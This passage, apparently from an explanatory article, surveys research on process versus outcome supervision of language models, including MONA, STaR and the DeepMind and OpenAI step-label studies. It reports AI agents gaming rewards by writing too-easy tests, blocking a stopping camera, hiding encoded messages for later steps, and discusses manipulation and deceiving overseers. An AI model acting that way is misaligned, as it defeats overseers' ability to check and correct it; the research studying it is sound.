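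If an AI gains a little money or influence by improper means and this helps with its task, ordinary outcome training would reinforce the behaviour, and the AI might do more of it each time. Karnofsky's scheme avoids this because the action's success doesn't affect training. Byrnes agrees that this solves the intended problem. It does so without anyone understanding the AI's thoughts, so the transparency in the original pitch is unnecessary.

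It would be needed for a different danger, an AI that behaves well throughout training and then seizes an opportunity it has never had before. Auditors approve of actions partly because of what they expect to follow, so an AI that is good at predicting audits will probably have expectations about the future. Byrnes thought it might come to have preferences about the future too. As long as these preferences lead to proposals that auditors like, training will strengthen them. Karnofsky considered this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding bad outcomes. Byrnes thought it was still a massive problem, and that long periods of hidden thinking would give the AI practice in the kind of planning that makes it dangerous.

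He also expected the scheme to make the AI much less capable. An AI designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This could be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can hardly tell it apart from thousands of similar proposals that achieve nothing. Either the auditor repeats much of the work, or the AI loses the ability to take steps that are right for reasons people can't see. Limiting the hidden thinking would ease Byrnes's worry about dangerous plans, but he doubted the AI could then do much useful work. He warned that all this depends on future AI learning somewhat as a human brain does, and may not apply to language models.

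### From approval to MONA

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind presented experiments on an idea that Byrnes considers the same as Karnofsky's. They called it MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is myopic because the reward for a step trains only that step, so an early action gets no credit for increasing a later reward. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer may think as far ahead as they like, using forecasts, research or the AI's own explanation, as long as they don't check what actually happened.

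This also rules out some rewards that look like process supervision. For example, a developer can score a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. That score is based on outcomes, so it brings back the incentive that MONA is supposed to remove.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. It learned to write tests that were too easy under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. In a simple grid world, a camera was supposed to stop an agent after it pushed a box into a hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and keep collecting reward, which the MONA agent didn't do. A loan-review task tested whether a model would pass encoded information to its later self, and MONA prevented this as well.

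The overseers didn't need to detect any of these tricks, because the method removed the reward for setting them up. But it doesn't protect against a trick that fits inside a single step, and the experiments were small and built around known ways to cheat. The loan task comes closest to a gain in transparency, because a model has less reason to hide a message in its text if a later step can't benefit from it, though the thinking within each step can still be as obscure as Byrnes's five hours.

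| Version | What people supervise | What stays hidden | Transparency it can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's small tasks | How the work is divided, and the result of each subtask | Computation inside each component | A legible structure, and more faithful reasoning while the components keep their separate roles |
| DeepMind's and OpenAI's step labels | Whether each written step is correct | How the model produced the step, and influences it didn't write down | Sound steps that the labellers could follow |
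| Karnofsky's approval in advance, and MONA | Whether each proposed action looks good before its results are known | All the thinking that led to the proposal | Proposals that a person can assess, with no promise about the reasoning behind them |

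## The objection that outcome supervision rewards unsound reasoning

The objection to outcome supervision is that a model trained only on right answers will write more and more solutions like the bakery one, in which two mistakes cancel out. The argument has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the final answer and ignores the steps.
2. Some traces with unsound steps reach the right answer.
3. Training on this reward makes such traces more common.

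The first claim is true by definition when a program only compares answers, and examples are enough to establish the second. The third is harder to establish, because training on right answers also rewards sound reasoning, which usually produces more right answers.

### Two papers from early 2022

DeepMind's team credited the objection to two recent papers. In one of them, *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on its own reasoning. They gave it a few worked examples, then repeatedly sampled reasoning traces from it, kept only those that ended in right answers, and retrained it on them. DeepMind later used the same loop, known as expert iteration, for its answer-only training.

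The method assumes that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues describe it as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which training moves the weights in this direction:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(answer is right) × ∇ log p(steps, answer | question) ]

The weight update is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second is the change in the weights that would make the whole trace more likely. A right answer therefore reinforces every step before it, including any unsound ones.

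Many of the questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. A model that guesses at random gets 20% of these right, and one that picks the option most similar in meaning to the question can get about 30%. A model can therefore easily be right for a bad reason. One question asks what a small dog is likely to bark up after a squirrel has run to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer was therefore "tree".

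For questions the model got wrong, the researchers also gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had never received the hint. When they left some hints in the training examples, the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. Asked where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was "train station".

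The paper's best evidence that training can spread bad reasoning comes from making the model's output more random. The model then reached more right answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on those traces made it generalize worse. On addition problems, its written working became meaningless and it stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues also warned that questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor explanations. They left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

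But their main method seems to have improved the reasoning. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 people to rank the explanations by how well they justified the answer. People were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's. The test was small and measured what people found convincing, but its result is evidence against the objection.

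The other paper, *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), states that chain-of-thought traces are often wrong even when the final answer is correct, and cites examples in the appendices of *STaR* and of the original chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues. But Wei's group only prompted their model, so their examples can't show the effect of rewarding correct answers. Creswell and colleagues built a modular system that selects facts and draws conclusions from them separately, so that the answer has to depend on the reasoning. Their paper supports the claim that unsound traces can reach right answers, but offers little evidence on whether training makes such traces more common.

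### When a shortcut spreads

A small calculation shows what the third premise depends on. Suppose a model uses an unsound shortcut in half of its traces and a sound method in the other half. The shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time and the sound method 60%. Out of 100 traces, 40 that use the shortcut and 30 that use the sound method have right answers. If training keeps only those, and the next model uses the two methods in the same proportions, the odds of the shortcut go from 1:1 to 4:3. Each further round multiplies them by 4/3 again:

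odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (accuracy of shortcut ÷ accuracy of sound method)ⁿ

After five rounds, the odds are about 4.2 to 1, so the model uses the shortcut in 81% of its traces. Its accuracy has meanwhile risen from 70% to 76%, so anyone who looks only at the answers will think training is going well.

The same filter can also remove a shortcut. The table shows the share of traces that use the shortcut at three levels of shortcut accuracy, with the sound method's accuracy fixed at 60%.

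| Round | Shortcut right 80% of the time | Shortcut right 50% of the time | Shortcut right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 3% |
| 3 | 70% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 81% | 29% | 0.01% |

A shortcut that works 10% of the time is almost gone after two rounds. The middle column is like guessing on a yes-or-no question, where guessing becomes less common but only slowly, which fits Zelikman and colleagues' warning. If the answer can be any whole number, a guess is nearly always wrong, so filtering removes guessing quickly.

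The calculation assumes that each method's accuracy stays fixed during training. But training may teach a model to make fewer mistakes with the sound method. If that method's accuracy rises above 80%, even the best shortcut in the table starts to become less common. On very hard problems, the sound method rarely succeeds, so training may favor even a poor shortcut. Whether answer-only training spreads unsound reasoning therefore depends on the problems and on how good the model already is.

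### DeepMind's experiment

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough test in November 2022, with a 70-billion-parameter language model and the school math problems of GSM8K. They used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Their two main models learned from very different amounts of human reasoning:

- **Answer-only training** started from a model with five worked examples in its prompt and ran up to five rounds of expert iteration, keeping every solution with the right final answer.
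- **Imitation** trained the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which the researchers count as process supervision.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. In the simplest setting, the researchers picked a random solution from those that reached the most common final answer. A program then checked the answers. To measure trace error, annotators rated solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, with two annotators per solution.

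The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% with answer-only training and 22.3% with imitation. Their trace error differed more. It was 19.8% with answer-only training and 11.4% with imitation, or about 40 solutions with faulty reasoning out of 200 compared with 23. For anyone who needs only the answer, answer-only training achieved similar accuracy with much less human-written data. It required one to four tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution.

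The researchers then used a reward model, either an ORM or a PRM, to choose among the 96 solutions. They added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and took the best-scored solution from the group with the highest total. They also used reward models to supply the reward during training. The table lists all ten versions that people rated. The lower end of each range counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did.

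| Training | Chosen by | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then answer-only | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Answer-only | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
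| Imitation, then answer-only | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| ORM as reward | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then ORM as reward | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then PRM as reward | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Choosing solutions with a reward model reduced both kinds of error. The ORM and PRM did about equally well, but people had labelled only 1,560 solutions for the PRM, so the researchers started it from the ORM's weights and adjusted them slightly. The experiment therefore can't show how well a PRM would do if trained on step labels alone.

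Lower trace error may also make it easier to detect when a system is wrong. Uesato and colleagues let some models decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. For the imitating model with a PRM, final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the remaining problems. This was about a fivefold reduction, compared with threefold for answer-only training. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when right answers usually come with right steps, but say this needs more study.

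### What caused the gap

The gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is the strongest evidence for the objection, but the two models also differed in how much human reasoning they had seen. One had learned from thousands of human-written solutions, and the other had five in its prompt. Imitation may have taught the model trained on those solutions to set out its work the way annotators expect, so the gap doesn't show that rewarding answers made the reasoning worse.

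The researchers didn't report trace error for the model before answer-only training, when it had only the five examples, but a remark about their method suggests that the error was high. When they trained the model, they discarded solutions from earlier rounds because those contained many trace errors that they didn't want it to copy. If trace error was high at the start, the model's reasoning may have become sounder during answer-only training.

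The cleaner comparison is between the imitating model before and after answer-only training, because both versions had seen the same human solutions. Final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. That rise is between one and two solutions in 200, and the researchers say it isn't statistically significant. When an ORM chose the solutions, trace error was slightly lower after answer-only training, at 3.7% compared with 4.4% before.

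These results don't rule out a moderate effect either. With 200 solutions per model and error rates of about 12%, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so trace error could have risen by several points without the experiment detecting it. The larger gap of 8.4 points is a little more than twice its own standard error, which doesn't account for disagreement between the raters.

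The raters disagreed considerably about which solutions contained mistakes. For answer-only training, at least one rater found a mistake in 31.7% of solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions overall, but most solutions were correct, and two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues think that mistakes are harder to spot when the final answer is right. Of the two main models, the one with answer-only training has more faulty solutions, whether one rater's objection is enough or both must object.

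The paper's introduction overstates these results. It says that all models trained directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4% at best, but this is true only of models that had not first been trained to imitate human solutions. After imitation training, the model trained only on final answers, with an ORM choosing its solutions, had a trace error of 3.7%. This was slightly below the 3.8% of the version that used a PRM both for training and for choosing solutions.

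### What the annotators marked as wrong

The kind of mistakes people found also matters. The paper's main example is the face-mask solution, which the researchers say they picked because it was bad. Its wording is garbled, but a reader can guess that it means 6 masks a day for 2 days, which makes 12. It is therefore a better example of illegible writing than of an invalid inference that happened to work.

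Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen solutions from the answer-only model that had right answers and at least one step marked as wrong. One is the bread-seller solution, where a second mistake cancels the first, which is just what the objection describes. The other four are more varied:

- In a problem about a leaking boat, the model works out that the boat took on 1.6 liters of water and then gives 16 as its final answer. The right answer doesn't follow from the steps at all.
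- In a classroom with 30 boys, the model writes that there are 3 boys, repeats several versions of this, and then uses the correct number to reach 123 children.
- In a problem about cookies, the annotator marked the step where 60 cookies at $0.10 cost $6. The only visible flaw is a tiny rounding error in the numbers the model sent to its calculator.
- In a problem about sea animals, an annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as a mistake. The researchers themselves would have called this solution correct.

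Five solutions are too few to estimate how many of the marked mistakes were serious. But trace error covers several kinds of problem, and only some involve reasoning that shouldn't have led to the right answer. The boat solution is perhaps the most worrying for anyone relying on the written steps, because the model must have got 16 from somewhere other than its stated result.

### Reward models that learned to check steps

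The ORM's agreement with the step labels complicates the objection. Although the ORM was trained on outcome labels, its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels (77%) across all steps in a human-labelled set.

Part of this is to be expected. If a solution starts correctly and goes wrong in its last step, its early steps have the outcome label "incorrect". The ORM can't detect a mistake that the model hasn't made yet, so it will probably rate those steps as correct, which agrees with the step labels. But this can't explain the result on the last step, where the ORM had the whole solution as input and its ratings still agreed more with the step labels.

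Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking steps was easier for the ORM to learn. It would have to solve the problem itself to check a final answer directly, but to check a step it often only has to detect an error such as 72 − 20 = 42. In school mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking steps also predicts the outcome well.

The ORM results support this explanation. When the ORM chose among the imitating model's solutions, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so an ORM that had learned only to recognise right answers would not have reduced it.

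The ORM also helped as a reward. Starting from the five examples, answer-only training gave a trace error of 12.4% when solutions were selected by ORM score. Training on the solutions the ORM scored highest instead reduced this to 5.5%, close to the 4.4% of the imitating model with the same kind of selection. The model trained this way used no step labels and none of GSM8K's human-written solutions except the five in the prompt.

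Training with the ORM also produced more correct answers than answer-only training. This is surprising at first, because the ORM only estimates whether an answer is correct, while answer-only training checks it exactly. When each model gave a single solution, choosing the most likely token at each step, final-answer error was 36.4% after answer-only training and 31.5% after training with the ORM. The researchers suggest that the ORM favours solutions that reach the correct answer through sound reasoning, and that a model learns more from those.

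These results narrow the objection. A reward model trained on outcome labels may still take the steps into account, even though the labels ignore them. Trace error was high when any solution with a matching final answer was rewarded, but most of that error went away when the reward came from a model that took the full solution as input. Both methods are outcome supervision, because all the feedback comes from final answers. The researchers framed the result slightly differently, concluding that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

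### Why mathematics may be a favourable case

Training rewarded the ORM for checking steps only because bad steps usually led to bad answers. If a shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time and the sound method 60%, an ORM that learns to recognise the shortcut should score it higher. Training a model on those scores would then teach it unsound reasoning, much as keeping every solution with a correct final answer does.

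Uesato and colleagues warn that the ORM's behaviour may be specific to the domain, and may depend on how hard it is for a model to find the answer without the steps. They expected outcome and process rewards to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. The answer to a GSM8K problem is always a whole number that a program can check, and few incorrect solutions end in the right number.

Other tasks can reward the wrong behaviour directly. A model rewarded for user-reported satisfaction may do better by manipulating users than by helping them. If so, manipulation is the shortcut with the higher accuracy in the calculation, and training on outcomes will make it more common. The researchers therefore recommend outcome-based feedback where results can be evaluated reliably and completely, and process-based feedback otherwise.

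Some users need sound steps even where final answers are easy to check. A student may learn nothing from a right answer with a confused explanation, and someone who asks a factual question can hardly rely on the answer without seeing its sources. The researchers measured trace error separately because it is hard to filter out. A program can discard every solution with a wrong answer, but it will still keep those that reach the right answer through bad steps.

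### Competition problems

Later studies of models trained by reinforcement learning on much harder mathematics found many solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested the model on four sets of problems, mostly from competitions, and had four people study the unsound solutions that reached the right answer.

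They sorted the flaws into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
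| Unproven assumptions | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Mistakes that don't affect the answer | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

This standard is stricter than the one DeepMind's annotators used, because several of the flaws here are gaps in a proof rather than false statements. A contestant would lose marks in a competition for dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, but the same omission doesn't always mean that a model found the answer in the wrong way.

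Miracle steps fit the objection better. One problem asked for every pair of functions that satisfies a given equation. The model tried two simple pairs, which failed, and then wrote down the correct pair with no explanation. It checked the equation for *n* = 1 and wrote that this pair was the only solution for all *n*.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some access to these answers. To test this, they made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model may have memorized answers from its original training data. However, they acknowledge that they found only a correlation, and that easy or guessable problems might explain some of it.

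If models partly remember answers to competition problems, answer-only filtering would favour sound reasoning less on those problems than on school mathematics. The model solved less than 20% of the harder problems in a single attempt, even with written reasoning. Suppose the sound method works 5% of the time on such a problem and a half-remembered answer is right 20% of the time. Each round of answer-only filtering would then multiply the odds of the model using the remembered answer rather than the sound method by four.

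The paper's most striking figures are harder to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the researchers gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem. It reached at least one right answer with sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems. Counting right answers regardless of reasoning raised that share by 31.2 percentage points. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one at least once on about 64% of problems. With so many attempts, a large gap between the two scores shows little about how often a typical right answer is unsound.

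Mang and colleagues also tried a reward that takes the reasoning into account. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller reward model used it to score the whole solution from 0 to 10. Unlike process supervision, this method doesn't label each step. Compared with training on answers alone, the new reward reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. The share of AIME problems the model solved soundly at least once rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

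Gemini wrote the marking schemes and also judged which solutions were sound. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts and found good agreement, with no sign that it favoured their method. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding reasoning can lead to fewer unsound solutions than rewarding answers. But it compares two trained models, so we can't tell from it whether answer-only training had increased the number of unsound solutions.

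More capable models from 2025 made similar mistakes. The researchers gave four leading systems 32 questions on which their own model had reached right answers only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 had the lowest share of right answers with unsound reasoning, at 4 of 29, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had the highest, at 12 of 25. The shares would probably be lower on ordinary problems, since the researchers chose questions that invite unsound solutions.

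### Before and during training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. Manual checks showed that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning before this training, so finding such solutions afterwards doesn't prove that the reward caused them. The paper also offers a theoretical argument that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning on the training problems, though it doesn't guarantee the same on new ones. By the calculation above, this can happen only if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does on the training problems.

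*FAPO* (2025) tracked solutions with flawed reasoning but right answers during training. These made up 20% to 40% of right-answer solutions across various language models. They were most common early in training and became much less common later, whereas the objection implies that they should become more common. They even seemed to help at first, because a model that couldn't yet reason correctly could still learn something from solutions that reached the right answer.

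The flawed solutions never disappeared, though. A reward based only on the answer gives flawed and sound solutions the same score if they reach the same answer, so it can keep a model using unreliable methods. When training penalized flawed solutions as well as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up performing significantly better.

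## The claim that process supervision makes reasoning interpretable

In DeepMind's study, process supervision led to sounder steps but not many more right answers. In OpenAI's May 2023 paper, Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision does produce more right answers, and that it also makes reasoning safer and easier to interpret. They tested the claim about answers in a large experiment, but supported the claims about safety and interpretability mostly with argument.

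### Labelling 75,000 solutions

The problems came from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition-level high-school problems. In a July 2023 talk for OpenAI's online forum, Lightman recalled that the best result was 6.9% when researchers released the set in 2021. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematical text but not on human preferences.

Labelling the steps took some expertise. Lightman said that the team ended up hiring mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's. Before starting on the main batch, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They knew each problem's final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want them to favour one route to the answer.

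A step passed if it was correct, made sense in context, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. Labellers marked a passing step positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it didn't. They marked any other step negative and stopped labelling the solution at that step.

The researchers published the full set of 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions as PRM800K. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, they trained on about 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set, leaving 500 for testing.

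The researchers mostly gave labellers "convincing" wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. They chose these because a reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, and each convincing wrong answer must contain at least one mistake that the PRM missed. The main batch had ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the PRM between rounds, so the new solutions targeted its latest weaknesses.

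Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. That mixture is useful for training a PRM, but it's a poor sample of GPT-4's reasoning, so nobody can use it to estimate how often GPT-4's right answers came from unsound steps.

### Picking one solution out of 1,860

GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. Each reward model selected the solution it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per training problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM.

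Lightman and colleagues also tried recent American exams that came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's original training data. Here the reward models chose among 100 solutions per question. (The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the separate exams add up to 234.)

| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
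| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by 29 problems out of 500. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from and held at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, did slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly.

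The exam results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. On all three AP exams, the ORM did worse than a majority vote, which uses no reward model, so part of the PRM's large lead over the ORM is due to the ORM's poor performance. In calculus, the PRM beat the majority vote by three questions.

A good reward model is most useful when right answers are rare. In one MATH problem, the task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. GPT-4 got this right about once in a thousand attempts, but the PRM still ranked a correct solution first. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but they report that the PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that GPT-4 solved only a few percent of the time.

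### The same solutions with different labels

The large experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the ORM and PRM learned from different solutions. Final-answer checking also marks solutions like the bakery one as correct, which might harm an ORM for reasons that wouldn't apply in every subject. Separating these effects would have taken far more human labels, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM instead of human labellers to train much smaller reward models, whose base models were trained with about 200 times less compute.

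They took up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- **Process labels from the large PRM.** It marked each step up to the first one it considered wrong.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A solution counted as correct only if the PRM accepted every step.
- **Outcome labels from the final answer.** A solution counted as correct if its answer matched the reference.

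The small models trained on process labels picked correct answers most often, regardless of how many solutions they were trained on. Models trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, noticeably ahead of those trained on outcome labels based on the final answer.

The difference between the two sets of outcome labels is relevant to the objection that outcome supervision rewards unsound reasoning, because the ORM evaluated solutions more accurately when those like the bakery one were no longer labelled correct. Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH probably exaggerates this problem, so they considered the PRM's outcome labels the fairer baseline. Process labels still gave better results than that baseline. In his talk, Lightman attributed the remaining gap to the more detailed feedback, and said that a lot more data might close it.

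On LessWrong, one commenter joked about being shocked that better training data from more human effort had produced a better result. The small-scale comparison answers this only in part. It gives every reward model the same solutions, but process labels still contain more information about each one, and the amount can be large. The information in a label is

bits = −log₂(probability of that label)

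If a model solves a problem half the time, learning that a solution is wrong gives 1 bit of information. If the model solves it 5% of the time, learning this gives only 0.07 bits, because almost every solution is wrong anyway. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning where it is gives another 3.3 bits. This calculation illustrates the researchers' credit-assignment argument and explains why they thought outcome labels would be least informative on hard problems.

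Choosing carefully which solutions to label also helped. In the small experiments, labelling convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random solutions. The researchers tried retraining the model that chose the solutions as they went along, but this was unstable and they couldn't work out why.

### Why DeepMind's result looked different

DeepMind had found that outcome reward models and process reward models were about equally good at picking right answers. OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and many more step labels, and Lightman and colleagues think the number of labels explains most of the conflict between the two results. DeepMind's annotators labelled 1,560 solutions, compared with OpenAI's 75,000. In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison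 DeepMind had made. Model size seems less important, since small reward models also benefited from step labels.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the OpenAI team didn't test whether more step labels would produce a gap on DeepMind's school problems. Those problems were short, which may also have made it easier for DeepMind's ORM to learn to check steps. But OpenAI's PRM was ahead even on the easiest MATH problems, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

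### Interpretable reasoning

Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision is "more likely to produce interpretable reasoning", because it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse. They don't define "interpretable". Legibility is the closest of the properties discussed earlier, though a reader could easily think the word implies faithfulness as well.

A direct test would be to train one model on step scores and another on final answers, then compare how well people could follow their reasoning. OpenAI's team used the scores only to choose among traces from one model, so they didn't run this test.

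A PRM might well pick clearer traces than an ORM, but OpenAI's team didn't report whether people found its chosen solutions easier to follow, or how often their steps were sound. A program judged the solutions by their final answers. DeepMind had measured soundness and found little difference between solutions chosen by a PRM and by an ORM. OpenAI's team also didn't test faithfulness, that is, whether GPT-4 relied on its written steps.

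Lightman made a stronger comparison in his talk, saying that models do better with step-level supervision than with end-to-end optimization, which "often results in uninterpretable, less aligned reasoning". But his team hadn't optimized a solution-writing model end to end, so the experiment didn't test this comparison. A few minutes later he called it an open question how to use the labels to train models that write better solutions.

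*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that testing a PRM by whether it picks right answers can mislead researchers about how good it is. PRMs trained on a common type of automatically estimated step label came to accept flawed reasoning behind right answers. OpenAI's labels came from people, so its PRM may not have this fault, but a score based on final answers wouldn't reveal the fault if it did.

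### An aligned chain of thought

Lightman and colleagues' other safety claim is that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", while outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. In the worst case, they say, a model could learn to exploit the gap between the proxy and what people want.

A LessWrong commenter who had read only an excerpt of the announcement found it hard to tell how much "alignment washing" OpenAI was doing, meaning how much it was presenting ordinary progress in mathematics as safety research. The commenter asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like, and what alignment means when the task is to solve a math problem.

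Lightman and colleagues partly answer this in their introduction, where they describe reaching the right answer through incorrect reasoning as "misaligned behavior". An aligned chain of thought in mathematics is then roughly one whose steps are sound and acceptable to people. That's a reasonable goal, but it's much narrower than the danger they mention. A model's mistake in factoring a polynomial doesn't show that it would cheat if it had the chance.

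Another participant thought there were compelling arguments for using the method to improve safety, but pointed out that the experiments were about capabilities and dealt with safety only by analogy. This seems right. The analogy is that if people can recognise a bad step in algebra, they can also recognise one in a plan, and training can discourage both. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a step valid, and a trained student can often check one immediately, whereas a step in a business plan may look harmless and still be part of a fraud.

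The word "directly" is also too strong. Even if developers used the PRM as a reward, the model would learn from a prediction of what labellers approve of, which is another proxy.

### A negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make an AI system safer, usually measured as lost performance. Suppose a safe training method gives a model that solves 70% of a set of problems, and a less safe method gives one that solves 75%. The tax is five percentage points, and a company under commercial pressure may choose the less safe method. If the safer method also performs better, the tax is negative and companies have a selfish reason to adopt it. Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a negative tax. OpenAI's announcement added the qualifier "at least in the math domain", and Lightman and colleagues also warn that nobody knew how far the result would generalize.

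To show a negative alignment tax, researchers need evidence that a method is both safer and better at the task. Process supervision's 5.8-point lead on MATH supports the claim that it performs better. The claim that it is safer depends on whether it makes reasoning interpretable and aligned, which the experiment didn't test. If process supervision is no safer, the lead shows only that OpenAI built a better reward model.

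Whether process supervision has a positive or negative alignment tax also depends on which costs are counted. A program can produce outcome labels for MATH almost for free, while the step labels took about a million human judgements, which Lightman called very expensive. A 2024 LessWrong post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, listed process supervision among its early examples and defined the tax broadly enough to include practical and development costs. One commenter replied that a method can improve a model and still be a tax if spending the same money on something else would have improved the model more. Another objected that some alignment work could make AI more useful on average but still leave a safe, very powerful AI harder to build than a dangerous one.

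Soon after the OpenAI paper appeared, Filan (2023) interviewed Jan Leike, one of its co-authors, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike said step-level feedback was much more effective in the mathematics experiment, but that it was "very unclear" whether it would compete in the long run with reinforcement learning on final answers. He was willing to accept a positive tax in one case, the AI that OpenAI wanted to build to help with alignment research. That system wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products, so it could be less capable than the alternative and still be very useful.

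Others discussed the same trade-off on LessWrong that summer, under a post about OpenAI's plan, *Introducing Superalignment*. One commenter considered process-based feedback "pretty much competitive" in most areas for the time being, but thought a gap could open quickly as AI systems improved. The commenter was referring to judging proposed actions on paper, which is closer to Karnofsky's idea than to step labels. The gap could open because overseers who know less than the AI may reject good proposals, much as in Byrnes's airplane example. The commenter also saw such a gap as a warning sign. If a system does much worse under human judgement than it could otherwise, it probably understands things its overseers don't, and it may be more likely to be deceiving them.

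### What step scores let people check

There is still good reason to expect process supervision to help with transparency, partly because a PRM scores each step. When a solution scores badly, a human reviewer can start with the lowest-scoring step instead of searching the whole solution for the mistake.

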